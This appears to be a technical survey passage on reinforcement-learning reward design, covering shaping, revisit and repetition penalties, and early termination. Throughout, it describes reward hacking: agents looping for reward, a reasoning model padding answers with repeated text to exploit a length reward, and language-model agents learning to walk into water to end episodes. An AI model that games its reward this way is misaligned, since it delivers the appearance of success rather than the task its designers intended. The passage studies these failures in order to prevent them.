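Ng and colleagues tested shaping on a task, described by Klassen, in which the agent had to collect numbered flags in a grid in order. The state recorded which flags the agent had collected. They based the potential on an estimate of how much of the task remained, so that it rose as the agent collected flags. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the whole history of visited states.

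A one-time bonus is simpler than a potential, but it can still change the best policy. In the corridor at γ = 0.95, a single bonus of 1 was enough to make the agent visit the side cell before walking to the goal. Any bonus above about 0.84 has the same effect, because its discounted value exceeds the 0.79 lost to the delay. A potential that rises after the first visit would also reward the agent on its return to A, but small penalties on later steps and a larger one at the goal would cancel that reward entirely, so the detour would never be worthwhile.

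One-time rewards suit tasks in which the designer wants the agent to hit the targets anyway, or does not mind a few detours. In CoastRunners, the agent would have an incentive to clear the lagoon once and then look for other targets along the course. The designer would need to add a separate reward for crossing the finishing line, since the agent would otherwise have no incentive to do so after hitting the last target. These are predictions based on how the game awards points, not training results.

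### Shaping in a grid with walls and lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared several shaping rewards in 160 training runs on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent has to cross a 9 × 9 grid to the opposite corner. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening blocks the way. LavaCrossing replaces the wall with lava, and stepping into it ends the episode without reward. The layout changes every episode. The agent earns a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, less a deduction for each step, and an episode ends after at most 324 steps.

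The agent had no memory and saw only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells. It learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy in small steps using a value estimate. Each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps, with γ = 0.99. Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered their main comparisons before the runs began.

The two main potentials tested both rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The straight-line potential ignores obstacles, while the shortest-path potential is based on the length of the shortest route around them. A third reward, the progress-only bonus, rewarded any increase in the straight-line potential but did not penalize decreases, which was also the flaw in the bicycle's reward.

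The table gives the main results. Average success is the area under the curve of success during training, on a scale from 0 to 1. Early deaths are the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| Task and view | Added reward | Average success | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 7 × 7 | None | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 of 10 | – |
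| Simple, 7 × 7 | Progress-only bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | – |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | None | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 of 10 | 0.225 |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | Progress-only bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 0.077 |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.61 | 3 of 10 | 0.533 |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0 of 10 | 0.289 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | None | 0.44 | 0.71 | 2 of 10 | 0.187 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1 of 10 | 0.582 |
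| Lava, 5 × 5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0 of 10 | 0.430 |
| Simple, 5 × 5 | None | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Simple, 5 × 5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.65 | 0.68 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Simple, 5 × 5 | Shifted shortest-path potential | 0.61 | 0.76 | 2 of 10 | – |

None of the 20 runs with the progress-only bonus learned either task. All ten runs without any added reward learned SimpleCrossing with the same view, so the bonus kept the agent from learning a task it could otherwise learn. When the trained agents always took their preferred action, they looped in at least 99.7 percent of test episodes.

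This happens because the bonus can make looping worth more than reaching the goal. The shortest loop between two neighbouring cells takes six actions: a step, two turns, a step back and two more turns. It earns up to about 0.118 per lap, so repeating it forever is worth up to 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0. An agent one step from the goal would get at most about 1.1 by entering it, including the bonus for the last step. The straight-line potential uses the same measure of distance but subtracts reward when the agent moves away, and most runs that used it learned.

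### What the guarantee leaves out

The shortest-path potential improved results on LavaCrossing compared with no added reward, though the improvement was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Khabibullaev and Dandekar had first examined why agents without shaping failed there. After the early deaths, most failures were episodes that ran out of time, and 88 percent of those ended before the agent had crossed the lava line. Whenever an agent that always took its preferred action ran out of time, it was looping. A potential that led through the opening helped the agent avoid these stuck loops. With the larger view, agents returned to an earlier state on 9 percent of steps under the shortest-path potential and 30 percent under the straight-line one.

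The straight-line potential brought no clear benefit, and with the larger view it more than doubled the early deaths, from 0.225 to 0.533. Part of the cause is Grześ's rule, which sets the potential to zero in final states. Both potentials are negative elsewhere, so entering any final state, including lava, earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned about 0.5 in shaping under the straight-line potential, while the best ordinary step earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal give the same total shaping reward, so dying is never the best policy, but an untrained agent has not yet learned this.

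The zero rule cannot be the only cause, because the shortest-path potential also rewards entering lava and raised early deaths only to 0.289 with the same view. Another likely reason is that the straight line to the goal often leads into the lava, while the shortest path goes around it. Lowering the potential beside the lava did not help either, and early deaths were 0.563. Under the zero rule, this change increases the reward for the final step into the lava.

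A different problem appeared on SimpleCrossing with the 5 × 5 view. Three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, and their agents looped in every test episode. Without discounting, their failed episodes had collected more reward in training than episodes that reached the goal, at 2.51 to 2.77 against 2.11 to 2.14. This suggested an explanation, because the shaping reward can be split into two parts:

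F(s, s′) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part rewards progress. The second part is positive when the potential is negative, so the agent receives a small reward on every step, even when it only turns round or bumps into a wall. Discounting makes this harmless over a whole episode, but PPO learns from individual steps and short stretches of an episode, and the training software also rescaled the rewards.

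Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except in final states, so that standing still earned a small penalty instead of a small reward. Two of ten runs still never learned. The change also weakened the signal for reaching the goal, because the last step now included a penalty of almost 1. The small reward on each step therefore cannot be the only cause of the loops.

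They suggest two other causes but did not test them. An agent with a small view may be unable to learn a value estimate that accounts for a potential based on its position in the whole grid. Rescaling the rewards may also have distorted the shaping. The failures could be partly due to chance, since the registered comparison between the shortest-path potential and no shaping on this task gave p = 0.22.

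## Penalising revisits

Potential-based shaping cannot remove a loop that earns the task's own reward, but a penalty for revisiting states can, because it takes more reward from an agent that loops than from one that moves on. Unlike shaping, though, such a penalty is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for grid worlds, and they caution that rewards with components such as stagnation penalties may change the best policy.

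Designers charge for repetition in four main ways:

- A step cost takes the same amount off the reward on every step.
- A fixed revisit penalty takes off the same amount each time the agent returns to a state it has already visited in the episode.
- A growing revisit penalty takes off more with each return to the same state.
- An observation penalty takes off a fixed amount whenever the agent receives an observation it has already received in the episode, even if the underlying state is different.

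A step penalty works in the corridor because an agent that loops is penalised forever, while one that walks to the goal is penalised for only five steps. At γ = 0.95, a penalty of more than about 0.10 per step makes the goal the better choice. But a step penalty does not detect repetition. The boat race already subtracts 1 from the reward on every step, and driving laps still earns no more than going back and forth, because both continue until time runs out and so receive the same total penalty. A step penalty can also give the agent a reason to end the episode early.

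A growing penalty eventually stops the agent from looping in the corridor, however small the penalty is at first. If the penalty is 0.05 for the first loop and rises by 0.05 with each further loop, then at γ = 0.95 the agent does best to loop three times and then walk to the goal. At γ = 0.99, it does best to loop 16 times first. A fixed penalty of 0.05 per loop would never stop the looping at either value of γ.

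The effect of a penalty for repeated observations depends on how much the agent can see. If it sees only the cell it stands on, the four plain cells between A and the goal look alike, so an agent that walks straight to the goal incurs the penalty three times.

### What the agent has to remember

Under a revisit or observation penalty, the same move can bring different rewards, depending on what the agent did earlier in the episode. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 0.1 each time it revisits a cell in the corridor. The first loop brings a penalty of 0.1, for going back to A. Every later loop brings 0.2, because the agent has by then visited the side cell too. At γ = 0.95, the best plan is to loop once and then walk to the goal, for a return of 8.21, compared with 8.15 for walking straight there and 7.84 for looping forever.

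To follow this plan, the agent needs a record of whether it has already visited the side cell. If its state is only the cell it occupies, and its policy gives one action for each state, it either always loops or never does, so its best choice is to go straight to the goal.

The reward function may keep a record that the agent lacks. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the reward code's memory lasts for the whole episode, but the agent sees only a 7 × 7 grid of cells. Such an agent can estimate the average penalty for a move, but it cannot tell a harmless first visit from a tenth.

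An agent may need very little memory to break out of a loop. In *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning*, Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015) studied an agent with no penalties and no value estimates. It records the states it has visited since its last reward. When it returns to one of them, it tries a random action there and keeps that action as its new choice. They proved that the agent's policy eventually settles if every state has an action that is certain to bring the agent closer to a reward and the agent keeps exploring all its options.

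However, each reward clears this agent's record of where it has been. In the corridor, it would earn 1 on returning to A, lose its record of having been there, and have no reason to change its choice. The method therefore only addresses loops that earn no reward.

Models that write text have an advantage here because their state always includes the information needed to recognise a repeated phrase. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines that state as the prompt plus every token the model has written so far.

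### A penalty that is only just large enough

Suppose the corridor's designer subtracts a penalty of p for each completed loop. A loop then earns 1 − p, and looping forever is worth 9.74 × (1 − p) at γ = 0.95. Walking to the goal is still worth 8.15, because an agent that walks straight there never completes a loop. Walking to the goal is therefore worth more than looping once p exceeds 1 − 8.15/9.74, or about 0.16.

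This threshold depends on details that a designer may not know or may later change:

| Steps to the goal | γ | Penalty per loop needed for the goal to win |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

With p = 0.2, the agent's best policy in the original corridor is to walk to the goal, but each loop still earns 0.8. If the designer moves the goal one step further away, looping forever is again the better policy, at 7.79 against 7.74. Looping is also better if something blocks the corridor, because the loop is then the only source of reward.

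A barely sufficient penalty also doesn't stop the agent from learning to loop. An untrained agent that moves at random is still far more likely to complete a loop than to walk straight to the goal. Until it finds the goal, its only reward is the 0.8 from the loop.

Once p exceeds 1, the agent loses reward on every loop. Reaching the goal then earns more than looping, whatever the distance to the goal or the discount factor, and an agent that has not yet found the goal has an incentive to try something else. To set such a penalty, the designer needs to know how much the loop earns but not how far away the goal is.

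### Why laps look like loops

A large penalty is safe in the corridor because the walk to the goal never revisits a cell. But in the boat race, the intended behaviour consists mostly of revisits. Over 50 steps, an agent going back and forth between two cells reaches one new cell and makes 49 revisits, while an agent driving laps as intended reaches seven new cells and makes 43 revisits.

Both agents earn 25 before the penalty, so deducting p per revisit leaves them with 25 − 49p and 25 − 43p. This breaks the tie by only 6p, and the whole difference arises in the first seven steps. From the eighth step on, every move by either agent is a revisit, so the penalty becomes a fixed deduction per step, and the gap would still be 6p in an episode of 100 steps.

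With p = 0.1, driving laps would earn 0.6 more reward than going back and forth, but missing one arrow reduces the reward by 3. The advantage would therefore have little effect on a learner that still makes mistakes on its laps.

A shorter memory separates the two behaviours much better. Suppose the agent is penalised only when it returns to a cell it occupied within the last four steps. Going back and forth returns it to a cell every two steps, so it still incurs 49 penalties, while a lap takes eight steps and incurs none. Any window from two to seven steps gives the same result.

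But a short window misses longer loops. Suppose A opens onto a ring instead of a side cell, and a trip round the ring takes six steps and earns 3 on the return to A. At γ = 0.95, circling forever is worth 8.76, more than the 8.15 for walking to the goal. With a four-step window, the agent is never penalised for circling. A six-step window would catch this loop but miss a seven-step one. The designer therefore has to know that every unwanted loop is shorter than any revisit the task requires.

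### Cycles in small grid worlds

*Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* (Wagner, Arndt and colleagues, 2023) used a revisit penalty to help agents explore. The agent keeps a history of each episode, and when it repeats an action in a state where it has already taken that action, it receives −1 for the move that led there. The penalty is the same for every repeat and the total has no limit, so ten repeats add up to −10. Moves that have led to cycles fall in value, so untried moves become the better options.

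The penalty was large compared with the task's reward. That reward was at most 1 before Wagner and colleagues multiplied it by a factor of 1 to 5, depending on the environment, so a single repeat could cancel between a fifth and all of the reward for success.

They also looked for cycles in five views of different sizes, from 9 × 9 cells down to 2 × 1. An agent that turns left four times is back where it started, wherever it stands. With a large view, it would have to learn this separately in each place, because each place looks different. In a small view, many places look the same, so what it learns in one carries over to others. The agent keeps a table of value estimates for each view and combines them to choose an action. These tables do not record the episode's history, so the agent learns which moves often lead to cycles and avoids them even on a first visit.

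In three of six MiniGrid tasks, this agent learned much faster than agents using other exploration methods. It was also the only one to solve River, where the player must push boulders into the water to make a crossing. Each result comes from three runs. In a separate test on a large grid with a locked door, an agent with the penalty applied to the largest view alone found the goal within 10,000 steps. An agent with optimistic starting values and all the views narrowly failed.

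The method performed poorly where objects varied a lot, because its tables treat a red key and a blue key as unrelated. When Wagner and colleagues gave all objects one colour, the agent did much better in the affected environment. A neural network trained with the penalty also solved a version of that environment, though they call this result preliminary.

The MiniGrid tasks reward the agent only for reaching the final goal, so an agent that looped on the way was stuck and earned nothing by looping. Any penalty makes such a loop worth less than zero, and there is no loop reward that the penalty might only barely outweigh.

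### Repeated observations in household tasks

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied an observation penalty to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They tested it mainly in ALFWorld, where an agent has at most 50 steps to complete a household task, such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine, using text commands.

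The reward function stores every observation from the episode. If the text of a new observation exactly matches a stored one, the agent loses 1/40 of the reward for success. In ALFWorld, every command that cannot work returns the message "Nothing happens." The agent therefore loses no reward for its first failed command in an episode, but it does for each later one, even if the command is different.

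For an episode of a given length, the total penalty depends only on how many different observations the agent receives. The agent can reduce it by seeing more of the house or by finishing sooner.

Dupty and colleagues report that a penalty of 1/10 of the success reward destabilised training and that 1/100 made no difference. An agent that repeated an observation on all 50 steps would lose five times the success reward at 1/10, 1.25 times at 1/40, and half at 1/100. At the highest setting, the penalty may have outweighed the task reward.

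The penalty applies to revisits across the whole episode, but the model's prompt contains only its most recent observations and actions. The model therefore cannot always tell whether a move will repeat a much earlier observation.

To isolate the effect of the penalty, Dupty and colleagues used PPO to train two agents, one with the penalty and one without, from the same starting model with the same settings and random seed. After 100 training steps, both agents played the same 128 episodes in scenes they had seen during training and another 128 in new scenes.

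| Measure | Seen scenes, no penalty | Seen scenes, penalty | New scenes, no penalty | New scenes, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate observations | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Moves to a location already visited | 68.6% | 41.3% | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Impossible commands after the first, per episode | 9.87 | 4.65 | 10.12 | 5.09 |
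| Success | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |

Successful episodes are shorter and leave less time for repetition, but the training record makes it unlikely that the drop in duplicates was a result of success instead of its cause. Around step 50, before the gap in success opened, both agents averaged 44.8 steps per episode and succeeded about 21 percent of the time. The agent without the penalty was already repeating 66.1 percent of its observations, against 51.5 percent for the other agent.

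The main weakness of this comparison is that each agent was trained only once, so the results do not show how much success would vary between runs with the same penalty.

A separate test compared the penalised agent, after 300 training steps, with an agent that Dupty and colleagues trained using GiGPO, the method that compares single steps taken from the same state. In new scenes, the penalised agent succeeded in 94.5 percent of episodes and the GiGPO agent in 82.8 percent. In seen scenes, the figures were 95.3 and 89.1 percent. The agents also used different learning algorithms, so the penalty may account for only part of the gap.

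Some details of that comparison favour GiGPO. In new scenes, its agent followed an impossible command with a possible one 78.1 percent of the time, against 64.6 percent for the penalised agent. Results from WebShop, a simulated online shop, also suggest that something besides reduced repetition contributed to the penalised agent's higher success rate. It succeeded in 78.3 percent of shopping tasks, compared with a published 65.0 percent for GiGPO, but its rate of repetitive actions was 40.8 percent, only slightly below the 43.3 percent that Dupty and colleagues measured for GiGPO.

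They acknowledge that larger models may loop less, and that both environments have small, well-defined sets of actions. Exact matching also suits ALFWorld, which describes the same situation in the same words each time. If each observation included a clock, no two would match and the penalty would never apply.

### Repeated text that earns reward

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a reward for length can lead them to repeat themselves. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A correct answer received a reward between 1 and 2, with more for a shorter response. A wrong answer received a penalty of up to 10 if the response was short and almost none if it was close to the length limit. They wanted the model to think for longer about problems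 it could not yet solve. With enough training, the model lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself.

Yeo and colleagues then added a penalty for repeated text. A program scans each response for runs of 40 tokens that have already occurred in it, and gives every token in the repeated run a reward of −0.05. With a limit of 14,336 tokens, one more token of padding reduces the penalty for a wrong answer by at most about 0.001, so the penalty for repeating a token is about 45 times the most it can gain. This is far above the level at which looping stops increasing the total reward in the corridor example.

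The model scored higher on the benchmarks and produced shorter reasoning with the penalty than without it. The penalty worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens instead of the whole response, presumably because the model could then more easily learn which tokens to avoid.

Yeo and colleagues gave the penalty its own discount factor. With a factor of 0.999 for the penalty and no discounting of the correctness reward, the model scored 58.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Without any discounting, it scored 55.7 percent. Using 0.99 for both reduced the score to 47.9 percent, below the 50.4 percent the model had scored before reinforcement learning. Discounting the correctness reward heavily gave early steps too little credit, and the model abandoned approaches too quickly.

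*Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, describes how models rewarded for length padded their responses with repeated phrases, so the developers added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences. But a length reward does not always lead to lasting repetition. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model rewarded for format and length repeated itself a good deal at first, mostly because of formatting errors. The repetition fell sharply after 15 training steps and stayed low.

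### Does the penalty punish useful backtracking?

A penalty on repetition also penalises legitimate repeats. An agent that has walked into a dead end has to revisit cells to get out, and a person checking a calculation writes some expressions twice.

In a grid, the penalty for backtracking is often tolerable. Leaving a dead end three cells deep takes three revisits. Staying there and bumping into the wall also counts as a revisit on every step, so after three steps the agent has been penalised just as much and is still stuck. The greater risk is that the agent learns to avoid side passages altogether, including the one that leads to the goal.

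Evidence from text generation supports the objection more strongly. *HAPO* (2025), which introduces a method for training models to reason concisely, tested a penalty equal to the share of a response's tokens that lie in repeated three-token sequences. A correct answer received a reward of 1, so a correct solution with half its tokens in such sequences would lose half of that reward. The penalty shortened responses but lowered accuracy by about 5, 8 and 9 percent on three mathematics tests. The paper suggests that the penalty was too strong, and that counting longer repeated sequences and giving the penalty a smaller weight might work better.

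The 40-token runs that Yeo and colleagues used fit this suggestion. A derivation often reuses short expressions but seldom repeats 40 tokens word for word. Before they added the penalty, their model used the word "alternatively", which often marks a change of approach, less as repetition increased. Verbatim repetition was replacing backtracking in that model. The two experiments' rewards also differ in other ways, so the experiments do not show how much of the difference in accuracy came from sequence length.

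Other designs try to avoid penalising ordinary reuse. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026) penalises any repetition of three-token sequences, in proportion to their share of the text, whereas *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies a penalty only when the share of repeated sequences passes a threshold. *VAGEN* (2025), which studies agents that act on images, subtracts 0.1 from the reward only if a response is both repetitive and wrong. This avoids penalising correct repeats, but the designer needs a reliable way to check whether each response is correct during training.

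Counting signs of repetition can be misleading without such a check. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) classed a response as looping if, for example, it contained more than 20 phrases of self-correction or repeated its step headings. A new reward for individual reasoning steps reduced the share of looping responses to 26.5 percent, from 48.1 percent under an earlier reward. Of the responses that still counted as looping, 42.5 percent reached the right answer. A penalty based on the same rule would have applied to these correct responses too.

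Backtracking and looping are also hard to separate because one can turn into the other. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that a surge of reflective sentences typically comes before a loop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They trained small models on example paths through a graph with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. At the junction, the examples took the correct branch 70 percent of the time and returned to the start 30 percent of the time.

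The correct branch was hard to learn. A model that cannot tell the five branches apart splits the 70 percent evenly among them, giving each a probability of 14 percent. Going back still has a probability of 30 percent, so the model goes back every time if it always takes its most probable action.

A penalty would end this loop if it made the probability of going back less than 0.14. The model would then guess a branch and be right about one time in five. Stopping the repetition does not teach the model the missing step, as with the ban on repeated tool calls in *Feedback That Backfires*.

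The number of repeats may be a better guide than their length. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) studied penalties that lower the scores of tokens that would continue a repeat, applied while a trained model writes. Many systems let a model choose only among its most probable tokens. Once the next token of a loop has a probability of about 0.9, it can be the only candidate left, and then the model cannot leave the loop.

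A penalty with an upper limit only raises the probability at which this happens, and models usually grow more confident as they repeat a passage. One penalty in the study grew with each use of a token but counted only the last 64 tokens. As in the ring example, the short memory let loops continue, here because it limited how large the penalty could become. In ten of eleven models, 56 to 99 percent of the test passages stayed locked in their loops. A penalty that counted uses over the whole text left none locked by the end of the test.

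Chen and Wang then compared two growing penalties on mathematics problems. DRY, a widely used method, applies from the third matching token and grows with the length of the matching text. It lowered the models' accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 points because derivations reuse expressions. The alternative grows with the number of repeats. It begins only when the same 24 tokens have been followed by the same next token twice before, and then at least triples with each further repeat. With this penalty, accuracy returned to its normal level. In 1,800 outputs with a fixed structure, such as tables and lists, only one loop ran to the length limit, compared with 150 under DRY and 319 under the default settings.

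Even this penalty interfered when the user wanted repetition. On a test with 16 copying tasks, two models made 160 attempts each. They succeeded 126 and 120 times with their default settings, 76 and 62 times under the penalty that counts repeats, and 29 and 17 times under DRY.

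## Ending the episode

A designer can end the episode when the agent repeats itself, instead of penalising the repetition and letting the agent continue. The learner then counts all later reward as zero. The agent loses whatever it would have earned by continuing, so the designer doesn't have to choose the size of a penalty. But if the agent would have lost reward by continuing, ending the episode leaves it better off.

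After an ordinary step, a bootstrapping learner adjusts its estimate towards r + γV(s′), the latest reward plus its discounted estimate for the new state. If the step ended the episode, the learner adjusts towards r alone. Removing γV(s′) acts as a penalty if V(s′) is positive and a bonus if V(s′) is negative.

Suppose the corridor's designer ends the episode as soon as the agent returns to A from the side cell. Looping then earns a single reward of 1 on the second step, worth 0.95 at γ = 0.95, while walking to the goal is still worth 8.15. An agent that loops loses the chance to reach the goal afterwards, which is worth 0.95² × 8.15 ≈ 7.35, far more than the 0.16 penalty that was just enough to prevent looping. Ending the episode also withstands changes to the corridor better than that penalty does, since walking to the goal is worth more than looping until the goal is 47 steps away.

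Before an untrained agent finds the goal, it learns to collect the reward of 1 and end the episode. Its value estimate for A then stops at 0.95 instead of climbing towards 9.74, so the goal has a much lower value to beat once the agent finds it.

### When the agent gains by stopping

If the designer also subtracts 0.5 on every step to make the agent hurry, the agent can still avoid both endings by moving back and forth in the corridor, because the rule applies only to the side cell.

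| Behaviour at γ = 0.95 | No step cost | Step cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loop once, which ends the episode | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| Wander in the corridor forever | 0 | −10 |
| Walk straight to the goal | 8.15 | 5.88 |

An agent that knows the way still does best by walking to the goal. But an agent that is still learning the way might set off down the corridor and reach the goal directly with probability p, and otherwise wander forever. Its expected return is then 5.88p − 10(1 − p), which exceeds the −0.03 from taking the exit only if p is above about 0.63. Without the step cost, p would only need to be above 0.12. The step cost therefore replaces this agent's incentive to loop with an incentive to exit.

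Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this effect in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Adding a constant κ to every reward changes the agent's objective by exactly κ times the probability that its episode is still running at a randomly chosen time step, where each step is γ times as likely to be chosen as the one before. A positive constant therefore rewards the agent for continuing the episode, and a negative one rewards it for stopping. Without termination, the constant would add the same amount to every policy's return, so it would not change how policies rank.

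Designers may add such a constant without intending this effect. Milosevic and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to walk with a reward of 1 minus effort. The 1 gives the agent a reason to stay within the limits beyond which its reward stops, even though it looks redundant. For a set of tasks with both positive and negative rewards, they added a fixed positive amount to each reward during training.

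### Imitation learners that run on or stop early

Some agents learn their reward from demonstrations, and the sign of that reward depends on the formula used. In Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, while another, log D, is always negative.

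*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) analyses the positive version with an ideal discriminator, which gives a reward R for each expert move and 0 for any other. An agent can copy the expert up to the last move before the goal. It can then either make that move, earn R and finish, or alternate forever between a wrong move and a correct one. From that point, looping earns R × γ/(1 − γ²), the same sum as the corridor's endless loop. This is at least R, the return from finishing, whenever γ is 0.618 or more, and designers usually set γ much higher.

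They then tested both signs in five MiniGrid tasks. In the first two, only success ends the episode. In the other three, the agent can also end it by failing, for example by opening the wrong door or touching lava. The constant rewards don't depend on the demonstrations. Each figure is the share of 60 test episodes that succeeded, from three training runs.

| Reward per step | Empty room | Locked door | Go to the red door | Red door, then blue | Avoid lava |
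|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, learned | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Positive, constant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative, learned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative, constant | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Either sign, learned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Agents given positive rewards almost never finished, and their episodes ran to the time limit. Agents given a constant negative reward solved the empty room every time, even though the reward contained no information about the goal, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. When any of four doors could end the episode, the agents headed for the nearest. Their success rate is 0.38 in the paper's table but 0.25 in its text, which is the rate expected if the correct door, the red one, is nearest one time in four.

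The last row uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for moves that resemble the expert's and negative for others. With an ideal discriminator, each wrong move in a loop subtracts as much reward as a correct one adds, so looping never yields more reward than finishing, provided the expert does not loop. The improvement over the learned negative reward is small in the red-door task, given only 60 episodes, and clearer in the lava task.

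The bias can differ between programs that implement the same algorithm. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests with the same three states. The agent can alternate between two of the states until time runs out or move to the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep alternating, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode at once.

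Three implementations of GAIL were given demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. Freire and colleagues trace the problem to implementations that wrongly assign a value of zero to final states. They warn that the resulting bias can inflate scores on tasks where it suits the goal, such as balancing a pole, where an agent that always prolongs its episodes will look skilled.

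### Language models that headed for the water

Agents that don't estimate values can also learn to end episodes early. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* includes a second gridworld, Island Navigation, in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into the surrounding water. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the episode ends when the agent enters the goal or the water.

When Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on this task, the reward rose slightly and then stayed low because the models had learned to walk into the water. Their written reasoning treated water tiles as the goal, probably because reaching either one ends the episode. A short episode that ended in the water also accumulated fewer step penalties than a long one spent wandering, so GRPO, which compares the returns of whole episodes, reinforced walking into the water.

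Suppose three episodes in a group of four wander for 50 steps and receive a total penalty of 50 each, while the fourth reaches the water after five steps. If entering the water adds no further penalty, the fourth episode has an advantage of about 1.73, and training makes its moves more likely. As in the corridor with a step penalty, the agent learns to take an exit it can always find instead of pursuing a goal it seldom reaches.

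The 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal in one of three training runs, where it scored about 45, close to the maximum. Much larger models, including GPT-5-mini, scored between 43.7 and 46.0 with no training on the task. A model that can already find the goal gains little by entering the water, so the danger is greatest for models that start out weak. Termination also misled agents in the lava experiments with shaping, where stepping into lava brought an immediate bonus.

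### One lap and no more

In the boat race from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, driving laps and going back and forth earn reward at the same rate, but ending the episode at the first revisited cell makes the lap worth more. An agent that steps onto an arrow tile and back has earned 1 when the episode ends. An agent that drives clockwise first revisits a cell on its eighth step, when it has completed a lap and earned 4.

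The rule also ends the episode after that lap for an agent that drives as intended. On the seventh step, this agent reaches the fourth arrow tile. Every move from there carries a penalty of 1 and ends the episode, whether the agent completes the lap, turns back or hits the wall, so the reward gives it no reason to complete the lap. If the designer later removed the rule, an agent that had learned to turn back at this point would go back and forth over the fourth arrow indefinitely.

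Ending the episode only when the agent returns to a cell it occupied within the last four steps would avoid this. An agent walking laps would then continue for the full 50 steps and earn 25, while the first step back to the previous cell would still end the episode. But the rule would cause problems for an untrained model. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged −24.20 over 50 steps before training, and it could raise that score to −1 by bumping into a wall on its first move, if that counted as a revisit.

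### The case for ending early

An agent that loops for the rest of an episode fills its training data with copies of the same few steps. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, measured the benefit of cutting off useless experience, using three simulated bodies that had to move forward without falling. Both algorithms they tested learned to move when a fall ended the episode but not when the episode continued. The usual bonus for each step spent upright cannot explain the difference, because they had removed it.

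They also derived a bound for environments without randomness, in which the agent can enter certain forbidden states but never leave them. If F of the S states are forbidden, the worst-case loss of reward during learning is at least S/(S − F + 1) times as large without termination as with it. With 100 states, half of them forbidden, this factor is about 2. The bound does not directly apply to loops, since an agent can leave a loop and the states in it may be useful. In the corridor, restarting would also bring no new experience, because the loop begins at the starting cell.

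Termination can also deprive the agent of experience it needs. In a lava maze, a random agent whose episodes end at the first mistake rarely gets far from its starting point. Sun and colleagues therefore added a recurrent network that summarises recent steps, to help the agent apply what it has learned to unfamiliar places. Their agent solved an easy maze in 10 of 10 trials and a hard one in 8 of 10. None of three existing methods solved the easy maze more than 4 times or the hard one more than twice. This comparison tests termination and the network together. The network helped most when every episode began at the same point.

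If the designer allows any loops before ending the episode, the agent has to know how many it has left. In a task where a simulated car could touch hazards a limited number of times, Sun and colleagues compared an agent that could see its remaining allowance with one whose episodes ended at the first contact. The second agent made fewer contacts and earned more reward, though they note that the stricter rule can fail where the task is impossible without some contact.

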